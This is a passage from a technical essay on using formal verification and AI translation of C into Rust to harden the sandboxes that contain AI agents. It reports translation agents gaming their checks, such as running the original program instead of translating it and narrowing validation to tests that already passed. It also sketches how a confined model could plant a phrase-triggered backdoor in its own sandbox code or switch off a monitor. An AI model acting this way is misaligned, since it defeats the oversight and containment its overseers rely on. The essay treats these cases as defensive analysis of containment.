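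It is less certain that people will actually do this checking. The Xena blog discusses a machine-checked proof by the AI company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions that determine what the theorem means take up about 5,600 lines, far fewer than for Signal, yet the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code for about 290 theorems, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main result of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

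Reading is also no guarantee of noticing mistakes. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. An expert would quickly notice the error in two lines, but might miss it in the middle of 26,000 lines.

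In this example, the mistake makes the theorem false, so attempts to prove it would have failed and revealed the problem. The same is true of many mistakes in mathematical definitions. Xena describes Axiom's proof of the classification as by far the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. In security, a successful proof is much weaker evidence of this, because the typical mistake is an omission. A noninterference theorem that ignores the clock is easier to prove, so the proof will succeed and people have to find the omission another way, such as by reintroducing old bugs.

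Keles's objection seems right about verified software in general. If a thousand projects a year each had 26,000 trusted lines, reading them all once would take about 130 person-years, and most of that reading would never get done. The objection is weaker for a laboratory with one containment boundary to protect. The laboratory could pay several independent teams to read every line, offer rewards for finding omissions, and require another review before any change to the specification. This would cost a trivial amount compared with training a leading model.

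Deciding what to write in those lines is a bigger problem. Cryptographers had been publishing definitions of Signal's security goals for about a decade, yet the AlphaProof Code team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of part of the protocol. Keles observes that precise definitions are harder to find for software that is closer to its users. For containment, this favours starting with the lowest layers, such as the isolation between virtual machines.

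## Translating C into Rust with AI

The lowest layers of a containment system, such as the kernel and the hypervisor, are written mostly in C. *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the US think tank IFP, cites estimates that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Developers can translate a C program into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most memory errors, instead of proving that the original has none. AI systems can now do much of this translation.

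### What the Rust compiler checks

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value's memory automatically, so it can't free the same memory twice. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any time, a value can have either any number of references that only read it or a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlast the value it refers to.

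These rules catch errors like the following one in C, where `jobs` is a list of numbers:

```c
int *first = &jobs[0];
jobs = realloc(jobs, new_size);
printf("%d", *first);
```

The function `realloc` enlarges the list. If there isn't enough room, it moves the list elsewhere and frees the old memory. The pointer `first` still holds the old address, where another part of the program may since have stored something else. A C compiler will build this program, at most with a warning. The same program in Rust looks like this:

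```rust
let first = &jobs[0];
jobs.push(7);
println!("{}", first);
```

Adding a number with `push` can also move the list. But `first` borrows from `jobs` until the last line, so nothing may change `jobs` before then, and the compiler rejects the program.

When the compiler can't work out a list position in advance, it inserts a check that stops the program before the program reads or writes past the end of the list. Rust programmers call this stop a panic. An attacker who can trigger a panic can shut the program down but can't use it to corrupt memory.

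Kernels and hypervisors also have to do things that no compiler can check, such as writing to a device's registers. Programmers put this code in blocks marked `unsafe`, where it can call C functions and follow raw pointers, which carry no more guarantees than pointers in C. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there. But a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that the safe parts of the program use, so the guarantee for the whole program depends on people writing these blocks correctly.

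Translating C into Rust takes much less work than proving the program correct because developers don't write a specification or a proof, and the compiler repeats its checks every time it builds the program. A 50,000-line program would take 500 person-years to verify by hand, according to the method that *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* uses to scale up from seL4. AI-written proofs have made such estimates look too high, but people still have to decide what to prove.

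It also provides weaker assurance. The `copy` routine that fills its destination with zeros would still compile in Rust. Researchers have proved that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, but nobody has verified the compiler that enforces them.

### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Google has the best data on how well these rules work in practice. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, but even six would make it only 1.2 per million lines.

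The flaw was a buffer overflow in an image decoder's unsafe code, and Google fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw impossible to exploit anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with regions that crash the program if it tries to access them.

About 4% of Android's Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe code has fewer flaws than this partly because programmers keep it in small, separate pieces and reviewers examine it more closely.

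The comparison favours Rust somewhat, since people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But the total number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

These figures mainly cover new code that people wrote in Rust. A machine translation of old C may have more unsafe code and can introduce mistakes that weren't in the original.

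### From C to ordinary Rust

The standard rule-based translator, C2Rust, converts C one construct at a time. Its main difficulty is that C pointers carry little information. If a function takes two pointers, `int *a` and `int *b`, their types don't show whether they may point to the same integer, whether either may be null, or how long they remain valid. A translator must know all three to replace them with Rust references. C2Rust therefore keeps the raw pointers and marks the code as unsafe, so the translated program behaves like the original and retains most of its memory errors.

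*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two translations of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter with 17,090 lines of C. C2Rust produced 46,002 lines of Rust with 5,158 raw pointer declarations. Reboot, the paper's own system, uses AI agents and produced 16,235 lines with no raw pointers or unsafe blocks.

Language models can infer what a pointer is for from the surrounding code and redesign data structures to suit Rust's rules. Dividing the work is the hard part. *ENCRUST* (Sim, 2026) splits each function in two. An outer wrapper keeps the old raw-pointer interface so that the rest of the program still works, and a language model writes a safe inner function. An agent then deals with the unsafe code that requires changes across the whole program.

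Reboot divides a program by features instead:

1. Agents remove features from the C program one or a few at a time, testing each smaller version. The smallest version of mujs can only print fixed text.
2. They translate the smallest version into Rust.
3. They restore the features in Rust one step at a time, and the tests have to pass before they continue.

Something then has to compare the old program with the new one. Ideally, it would establish this:

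`C(x) is well defined ⟹ Rust(x) = C(x)` for every input x

The Rust version only has to match the C program on inputs for which the C program's behavior is defined, because the C standard doesn't define what a program does after certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array. A few translation tools try to prove with automatic solvers that the two versions give the same output, but most only test it. In differential fuzzing, a program generates random inputs, runs both versions on each one and reports any difference.

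Google's security team used AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images, in Rust. According to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026), the Rust version was about as fast as the original, but the translation still needed human oversight.

Runtime Verification did something similar with a piece of the Linux kernel that once had a serious flaw. The C code counts items to decide how much memory to reserve, then writes them in a separate pass. The flaw was a mismatch between the two passes. The company kept both in its test version, because reserving plenty of memory instead would have made the test meaningless by ruling out the flaw.

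### Results on whole programs

Wang and colleagues translated six interpreters. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780 and needed 1 to 11 short interventions by a person. Interpreters matter for containment because they run code that an agent has written. The table shows three of the six and a much larger project, the rewrite of Bun.

| Program | Original size | Tests used during translation | New tests afterwards | Unsafe code left |
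|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 lines of C | all 851 passed | 92% passed | none |
| mujs | 17,090 lines of C | all 187 passed | 75% passed | none |
| pocketpy | 23,271 lines of C | all 83 passed | 62% passed | none |
| Bun | 535,496 lines of Zig | all passed | not reported | about 4% of lines |

The agents could keep working until the given tests passed, so the new tests are a better measure of how faithful the translations are. A larger test of mujs gave a similar result, with the Rust version passing 84% of the official JavaScript tests that the C version passes. When the agents translated mujs in one piece, without first removing features, the Rust version passed only 36%.

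To measure the effect on security, the team put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated it again. Fourteen disappeared. Four more could no longer corrupt memory but could still cause a crash or another failure. The remaining two let an attacker exhaust the program's stack, which Rust doesn't prevent. In five of the six programs, a typical test took 28 to 51% longer in Rust.

Bun runs JavaScript programs, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, so it is already part of the software around some AI agents. Its developers wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner, Bun's creator, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

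Two or more copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Bun also had an unusually good test suite, with over a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. All the tests passed before the merge, but the translation still introduced 19 known regressions, which the developers have since fixed. In one, a line that updated data was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of release builds, so the update stopped happening.

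Another regression involved an old bug, a write just past the end of a list, which the translation copied and made easier to reach. Until the developers fixed it, Rust made the program panic instead of writing there. The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the old one.

### When the checks miss mistakes

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) tested the published output of 11 AI translators. Hassnain ran the C and Rust versions on generated inputs and counted a difference only if the C version's behaviour was well defined. The output of all 11 translators included faulty translations, with 160 defects in total. The translators' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of these, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault.

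The true number of defects is probably higher. When Hassnain planted bugs to test the new checks, the checks caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the translator. Some translators date from 2024 and used weaker models than today's, but others are from 2026.

One of the faulty functions was supposed to add the first n bytes of a text to a buffer. The Rust version ignored n, so a request to add one byte of "hello" added all five. This is memory-safe because the buffer grows. But if the text were a message followed by a password, the function would reveal the password.

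Formal tools can miss mistakes too. A translator called VERT turned a function that computes n(2n − 1) into Rust code that computes n², yet recorded a pass after running a model checker, a tool that examines every input within set limits. Because of a mistake in its set-up, the model checker never compared the two results. Even a comparison would have found no difference, because the limits allowed only 0 and 1 for n, the two values for which the formulas are equal.

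Agents can also undermine a check. When Wang and colleagues had Reboot translate pocketpy in one piece, an agent first produced a program that just ran the original C program instead of translating it. In a second attempt, the agent managing the others told the validators to check only the tests that already passed. This met the workflow's formal rules without any real validation, and the same thing happened when a fresh manager repeated the work as a double check. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the task being too complex for the agents, which is why Reboot normally divides it into smaller steps.

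### DARPA's TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds research on these problems through its TRACTOR programme, short for "Translating All C to Rust". DARPA's *TRACTOR* sets the goal of matching the quality and style of code written by a skilled Rust developer. Teams combine language models with older methods of program analysis, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports one award of $5 million to researchers at four universities.

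Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a simple way to keep unsafe code out of a model's Rust translations. The translator adds `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` to each file, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe block, and the model retries until the file compiles or the attempts run out. This works only for the new code. Existing C programs need wrappers to call it, and those wrappers often have to contain unsafe blocks.

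Hassnain tested 149 translations that one system, ACTOR, had produced from a DARPA test collection, and found defects in 36. Of those 36 translations, 26 had passed DARPA's hidden tests. About half of the defects concerned reading numbers. For example, C's standard functions accept " 12" with a space in front, but Rust's usual function rejects it. This difference could weaken the containment of a sandbox that reads its limit on network connections from a settings file, if the translated version can't read a number with a stray space and continues without a limit.

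The Great Refactor would apply such tools on a much larger scale. IFP proposes a non-profit that would translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030, for about $100 million over five years. The US government would provide $50–75 million, and technology companies could contribute 30 to 40% of the total. A summary on daily.dev lists funding among the project's main challenges.

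IFP estimates savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that a flaw costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million. At the resulting average of $27,000 per flaw, the estimate implies about 740 memory-safety flaws per million lines, which is close to Android's historical figure.

The budget of $1 per line also looks reasonable. Bun's translation cost about 31 cents per line in model use. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, leaving most of the money for reviewing the code and persuading people to adopt it.

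Adoption may be the harder problem, because the original libraries keep changing. Willison (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, asking whether its new Rust clones will keep up with its fixes. A clone that misses those fixes may have fewer memory errors than the original but more flaws of other kinds.

### SymCrypt: Rust code with proofs

Microsoft combines Rust and formal verification in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Its engineers write new algorithms in safe Rust, and a separate group proves in Lean that the code follows the published standards. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces complete proofs for two algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM, in code that test versions of Windows already use.

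A tool called Aeneas makes the connection by turning Rust code into mathematical functions in Lean. One step of ML-KEM, called `ntt`, changes a list of 256 numbers in place. In Lean it becomes a function that takes one list and returns another, or reports a panic. The theorem has roughly this form:

`valid(a) ⟹ decode(ntt(a)) = Spec.ntt(decode(a))` for every list a

Here `Spec.ntt` follows the text of the standard almost line by line, and `decode` converts the computer's numbers into the mathematical objects the standard describes. The theorem also rules out a panic.

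Rust makes such proofs easier because the compiler already checks some of what must be proved. The specification of `copy` required that the source and destination not overlap, and somebody had to prove this at every call. In safe Rust, the compiler ensures it, because a reference that can change the destination can't overlap with one that reads the source.

AI agents help draft the specifications, which people review, and the agents write and repair the proofs. The agents don't have to change the Rust code, so a proof can't succeed because an agent has quietly simplified the program. People still have to trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and some short descriptions of special processor instructions. Microsoft shows developers a web page for each verified function that lists its conditions and remaining assumptions, which gives them a chance to notice when a theorem is too weak.

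A program with a proof like this doesn't need to match an older C version, so an AI translator could change anything as long as the result met the specification. But Microsoft could start from standards that cryptographers had published, and no comparable standards exist for sandboxes.

### What translation can do for a sandbox

Some of the software that contains agents is already memory-safe. Amazon wrote Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines for its cloud services, in Rust. Google wrote gVisor, the software-only kernel mentioned earlier, in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors by managing memory automatically.

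Firecracker and gVisor both run on Linux, which is mostly C. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, but it relies on KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, which has about 150,000. The whole kernel has about 40 million. An agent that can't find a memory error in Firecracker may still find one in KVM. gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of an agent's requests itself and using only a limited set of the host kernel's functions.

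Translating all of Linux at Bun's price would cost about $12 million in model use, so money isn't the main obstacle. Bun's developers could test nearly everything their program does on a handful of machines, but much of Linux consists of drivers for particular devices, which nobody can test properly without the hardware. A kernel also needs more unsafe code than most programs. It makes more sense to start with the parts an agent can reach, such as KVM and the code that reads network packets and files. Developers have begun to use Rust in the kernel, and Android's version already has one Rust driver in production. If someone proves that Linux has no memory errors, as Irving forecasts, some of this translation may be unnecessary.

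Even a perfect translation would not remove logic errors, wrong permissions or hardware weaknesses such as row-hammer and direct memory access. It would also need some unsafe code to work with devices and C libraries, and one mistake in that code can undo Rust's guarantee of memory safety.

If a monitor panics on a malformed message, the agent it was watching should stop too. Otherwise an agent could switch off its own supervision by sending one bad message.

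If a laboratory uses a model to translate the software that confines it, the model could help itself escape by adding a hidden exception to an access check, such as approving any request that contains a certain phrase. The Rust compiler would accept this, and random tests would almost never include the phrase. Trying to prove that the old and new versions behave identically would expose the change, provided the model can't alter the comparison. Without such a proof, the laboratory should use a different model for the translation, keep the tests where that model can't access them, and have people read every line that determines what an agent may do.

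## Bugs found in verified software

Testers have found bugs in verified software, even though a proof of a program's behaviour is supposed to rule out errors that memory safety still allows. These bugs came from wrong or incomplete specifications, unverified code around the verified part, false assumptions about the environment, and faults in the proof tools.

### CompCert in 2011

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its output behaves as the source code requires. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source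 compilers.

CompCert also had bugs. One test function returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. When compiled with CompCert, it returned 0, apparently because CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, about 4.3 billion. This bug and five like it were in unverified code in the front end, the part of a compiler that reads source code.

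Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of numbers inside an instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that exceeded the limit. The next tool in the chain rejected these instructions, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would, so the bugs caused error messages instead of faulty programs.

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for six years of processor time and found no wrong results from its verified optimisations. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisations. This is unusually good evidence for verification, because the same test found many bugs in similar software without proofs.

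### Three distributed systems in 2017

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). The prototypes' developers had proved that the code correctly implements the protocols the servers use to coordinate. A thin, mostly unverified layer of code, called the shim, connected the verified code to the network and the disk.

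"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the shim, the unverified code that connects the verified code to the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. None were in the protocols, where even mature unverified systems often have bugs.

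Most of the shim bugs were ordinary mistakes. Verdi's shim treated each network read as a complete request, even when it returned only part of one. It also used line breaks to separate commands without checking for line breaks in the data that clients sent, so a client could slip extra commands into a single request. Another Verdi bug was a stack overflow in code generated from a verified function. It could crash a server when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't cover stack use.

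IronFleet's specification bug was harder to notice. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and most applications expect the server to carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. If a request to withdraw $100 had been delivered twice, the modified server could have withdrawn $200. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider the feature part of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

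### The libcrux dispute of 2026

libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, which marketed its verification methods as giving "the highest level of assurance". In late 2025 it silently produced wrong results on some platforms, as Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) recounts. Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, published five more flaws in libcrux and related libraries on February 5, 2026.

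One bug was in hpke-rs, a Rust encryption library that numbers each message it encrypts. Using the same number twice with one key can let an attacker read or forge messages. hpke-rs stored the number in 32 bits, so the count silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, or about 50 days at 1,000 messages a second. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

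A week later, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the company had verified many core modules of its two newest algorithms but not all of libcrux. Bhargavan attributed the two bugs the post discussed to unverified code and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". An older library, HACL*, has a similar record. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the generated code to different platforms. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

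Symbolic Software then examined the verified part. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, and one false statement in a proof. (CE Labs is a spin-off that Cryspen announced in June 2026.) One of the specification errors concerns a function that expands a compressed number y of d bits:

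`correct: ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋`

`specified: ⌊(3329·y + 1664) / 2^d⌋`

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, so adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Here the divisor is 2^d, so the formula should add 2^(d−1). The specification adds 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down, and belongs in a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. For y = 0 and d = 1, the specification therefore gives 832 instead of 0.

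The Rust code used the correct formula, so users got correct results. Because the code didn't match the wrong definition, no valid proof that it did could exist, and trying to complete one would have exposed the error. Symbolic Software argues instead that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matches that definition. The error survived for 18 months because Cryspen's build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated run that ever checked the proof containing the false statement, although Bhargavan had written that every change had to pass verification again before developers merged it.

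These three findings don't contradict Bhargavan's claim if "verified code" means only the code that runs. But Cryspen's documentation listed modules as verified for correctness when nobody was routinely checking their proofs, and users had no reason to suspect this. A laboratory that relies on someone else's proofs should rerun them itself.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives a later total of thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differ in how well they document and check their proofs. Cryspen (2026) credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems it fixed in hpke-rs. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's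 *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi. In April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* extended the criticism to hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into a form suitable for proofs.

### lean-zip and the Lean tools

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is roughly this:

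`size(x) < 1 GB ⟹ decompress(compress(x)) = x` for every string of bytes x

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or 105 million runs in total. It found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

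One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which no theorem covered. The reader didn't check the size stated in a file's header, so a file with a false size could make the program run out of memory. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, a calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved a tiny one. An April release of Lean fixed this (Lean, 2026).

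The theorem is weaker than it looks, because a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would supply other files. lean-zip's developers proved further theorems about the compression format, but Lean is also a memory-safe language, so the fuzzing result may be due as much to the language as to the proofs.

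Lean's proof checker also had flaws, which an earlier section described. According to the timeline in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was public for three days before anyone traced it to a bug in the checker. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, commented that "this is going to keep happening."

### Where the bugs were

| Software | What the proofs covered | Specification | Unverified code | Environment | Proof tools |
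|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | compilation after the front end | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | protocols and the code that implements them | 2 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| libcrux and related libraries | many core modules | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| lean-zip | compression and decompression | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table lists the false statement in libcrux's proof under "tools" because the build system skipped the check that would have caught it. The Verdi stack bug could equally go under "environment".

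Unverified code accounts for 27 of the 39 bugs, or about 70%. An agent trying to escape would probably also do best to attack this code, for example the part of a sandbox that unpacks requests before passing them to a verified component. Such code can be short. In the three distributed systems, the parts where verified code met everything else typically had only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for just these parts, and the tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

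The counts probably understate specification errors, because a fuzzer can detect a crash but not a requirement missing from the specification. People found the errors in IronFleet and libcrux by reading, which is much slower than fuzzing.

### Software without a specification

Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, thinks the problem goes deeper because most software has no specification at all. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (June 2025) illustrates this with a story in which aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless it verifies the GCC compiler within a year. Dodds thinks this would be possible with enough money and mathematicians, because people already know what a compiler should do and have verified a smaller one. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody could say precisely what to prove.

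According to Dodds, useful specifications tend to have five features:

- they are mathematically simple;
- people can reason about them easily;
- they describe a system with a clear boundary;
- designers and users agree on them;
- they change little when the system changes.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, and they are the best-known successes of formal verification. Dodds argues that verification is expensive but not difficult once a good specification exists. Dodds doubts that anyone could write a precise and coherent specification for most other software.

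Events since then mostly support this view. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but many of the new proofs cover the kinds of software on Dodds's list. Verified Garbage, for example, covers every algorithm that a popular Python cryptography package uses, all of which already had specifications. Claude's Python interpreter is a partial exception, because Python had no complete formal standard.

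The argument is strongest against proofs of full correctness, because nobody can specify everything a browser should do. A narrower property, such as "this browser never makes a memory error", can be stated precisely, and Dodds gives Rust's memory rules as an example of a simple specification. Containment rules also concern what must never happen, so a laboratory can write them without specifying what makes an agent's work good.

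### Proofs about the physical world

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark want to extend proofs beyond software. They argue that people should redesign infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, so that it can be proved safe even against very capable AI.

Critics object that proofs work for programs because a program consists of symbols that follow exact rules. Biology and chemistry have no complete set of such rules. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless would require describing every way it might affect a human body, including indirect ways nobody has thought of.

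Omohundro replies that physicists already know the fundamental laws governing everyday matter, and that each branch of engineering has reliable models based on them. Designers also don't have to prove things about arbitrary systems, because they can build new ones with proof in mind. Omohundro expected AI to do the difficult mathematics soon.

He was right about the mathematics, and Amazon's engine shows the value of designing for proof. But knowing the laws of physics isn't enough. Engineers use different approximations for fluids, semiconductors and optical fibre, and they add safety margins for effects these leave out. Most of these approximations have not been proved to follow from the fundamental laws. The row-hammer attack, for example, is consistent with known physics, but the usual model of memory leaves it out because the detail needed to include it would make proofs much harder.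 Even a perfect model would describe the chip as designed, and someone would still have to establish that the chip in the server matches the design.

Omohundro also makes the more modest claim that designers can prove a specified class of attackers can't break specified rules. seL4's developers have done this for a kernel, under the assumptions listed earlier. Such proofs can help with containment, but they can't establish that an AI system is harmless in general.

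### A list of permitted effects

In the critics' best example, which involves only software, a program sends a database server on the internet a series of ordinary requests that together trigger an unknown bug in the server. Proving that a program will never do this would require a description of every server it might contact.

Containment is easier because it doesn't require predicting what the agent's messages will do elsewhere. It only has to limit where they can go. If L is the list of permitted effects, the rule might be:

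`e crosses the boundary ⟹ e ∈ L` for every effect e

This is short, and omissions from L are easier to notice than omissions from a list of forbidden effects. Leaving a harmless effect off L stops the agent from doing part of its job, which somebody will probably notice, but if a dangerous effect is missing from a list of forbidden ones, everything seems to work until an agent uses it.

The hard part is choosing L. If L includes requests to the database, the agent can send the series of requests that triggers the bug, and the theorem will still be true. Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that may read customer records and post to a public website can publish the records. With 100 permissions, L's designers would have to consider 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

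The list also covers only effects that somebody has defined. If those effects are network messages and file writes, a program can leak data through a covert channel of the kind Lampson described without breaking the rule.

Memory isolation suits formal specification by Dodds's criteria, because the rule that no virtual machine can read another's pages is simple, has a clear boundary and rarely changes. An agent's permissions meet fewer of the criteria, because they depend on its task, people disagree about them, and they may change every week. Containment is therefore easier than proving that an AI system is safe, but only its lower layers are as easy to specify as the software verified so far.

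### Specifications written by AI

Long lists of permissions are the sort of work a laboratory would want to give to AI. There are few hard numbers on how well AI writes specifications. In the largest example so far, the Signal project, Chaudhuri and colleagues put two old bugs back into the code, and the specifications ruled out both.

Two bugs are too few to tell us much. If a specification misses a proportion p of possible faults, the chance that it catches all of n randomly chosen ones is:

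`(1 − p)^n`

A specification that missed half of all faults would still catch two out of two about 25% of the time. Catching 300 out of 300 random faults would be good evidence that a specification misses few faults of that kind, because one that missed 1% of them would do so only about 5% of the time.

Human experts make errors too. Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote the two wrong ML-KEM definitions, and both were in the first version of the file. A model that made fewer such errors could reasonably replace an expert, unless it is the model the sandbox has to contain. If that model were trying to escape, it could introduce errors deliberately, so a low average error rate wouldn't be enough.

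Software can help find errors in a specification, no matter who wrote it. After the IronFleet case, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables small parts of a program by changing conditions, blocking updates or removing statements. If the damaged program still passes verification, the specification may not require whatever that part did. People can also try to prove simple facts about the specification itself, such as that expanding a compressed zero gives zero. This proof would have failed for the ML-KEM specification, which gives 832. AI could generate thousands of such checks cheaply, and a laboratory could use a different model for this from the one that wrote the specification.

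Disabling parts of a program reveals a missing requirement only if the program already does what the specification should require. If a sandbox's programmers never thought to erase memory between jobs, there is no erasing code to disable, and the test won't reveal that the specification is missing this requirement.

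## Leaks through hardware timing

Most isolation proofs similarly leave out time. A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories close to its cores, because main memory is slow. Reading a cached value takes a few processor cycles, while reading an uncached one can take hundreds. If two programs take turns on a core, the first changes the contents of the cache, which changes how fast the second runs.

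### A proof without a clock

Suppose program A holds a secret bit and uses a lot of memory if the bit is 1 and very little if it is 0. Program B runs next. If A used a lot of memory, less of B's data is still in the cache, so B runs more slowly. B's running time therefore reveals something about the bit, even though B never reads A's memory.

The noninterference theorem for this system can still be true, because B reads the same values from memory whatever A's secret is. On the real machine, B also observes how long its work took. The model behind the proof has no caches and no clock, so it can't represent differences in timing, and seL4's confidentiality proofs have the same limitation. The model also leaves out predictors, which record a program's past behaviour so that the processor can guess what it will do next.

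Adding all this to the model isn't practical. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, explain that manufacturers leave these details unspecified so they can keep improving their designs. Even a complete description would be far too complex to reason about.

The leak is a side channel if A leaks the bit by accident, and one of Lampson's covert channels if A leaks it on purpose. In a covert channel, A can make the signal as clear as the hardware allows.

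### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected most of the world's computers. Both arise because processors guess which instructions a program will need next and start on them before finding out. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work has already changed the caches.

Meltdown mainly affected Intel processors, which could work ahead using the kernel's data before enforcing the rule that ordinary programs may not read it. Spectre made the processor work ahead on a victim program's secrets in ways the program's code normally never would. In both cases, an attacker could recover the data from timing. Developers countered Meltdown by hiding most of the kernel's memory while ordinary programs run, and manufacturers removed the flaw from later processors. Spectre has been much harder to eliminate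 because processors depend on prediction for their speed.

Spectre can make even verified code leak secrets. A proof about a program covers the instructions the program is supposed to execute, but not those the processor executes speculatively and then discards.

### What recent disclosures mean for shared machines

Researchers are still finding ways around the defences. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that two MIT researchers got past Intel's and AMD's protections and read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. In September 2026, another group disclosed a Spectre variant that affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors, according to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026).

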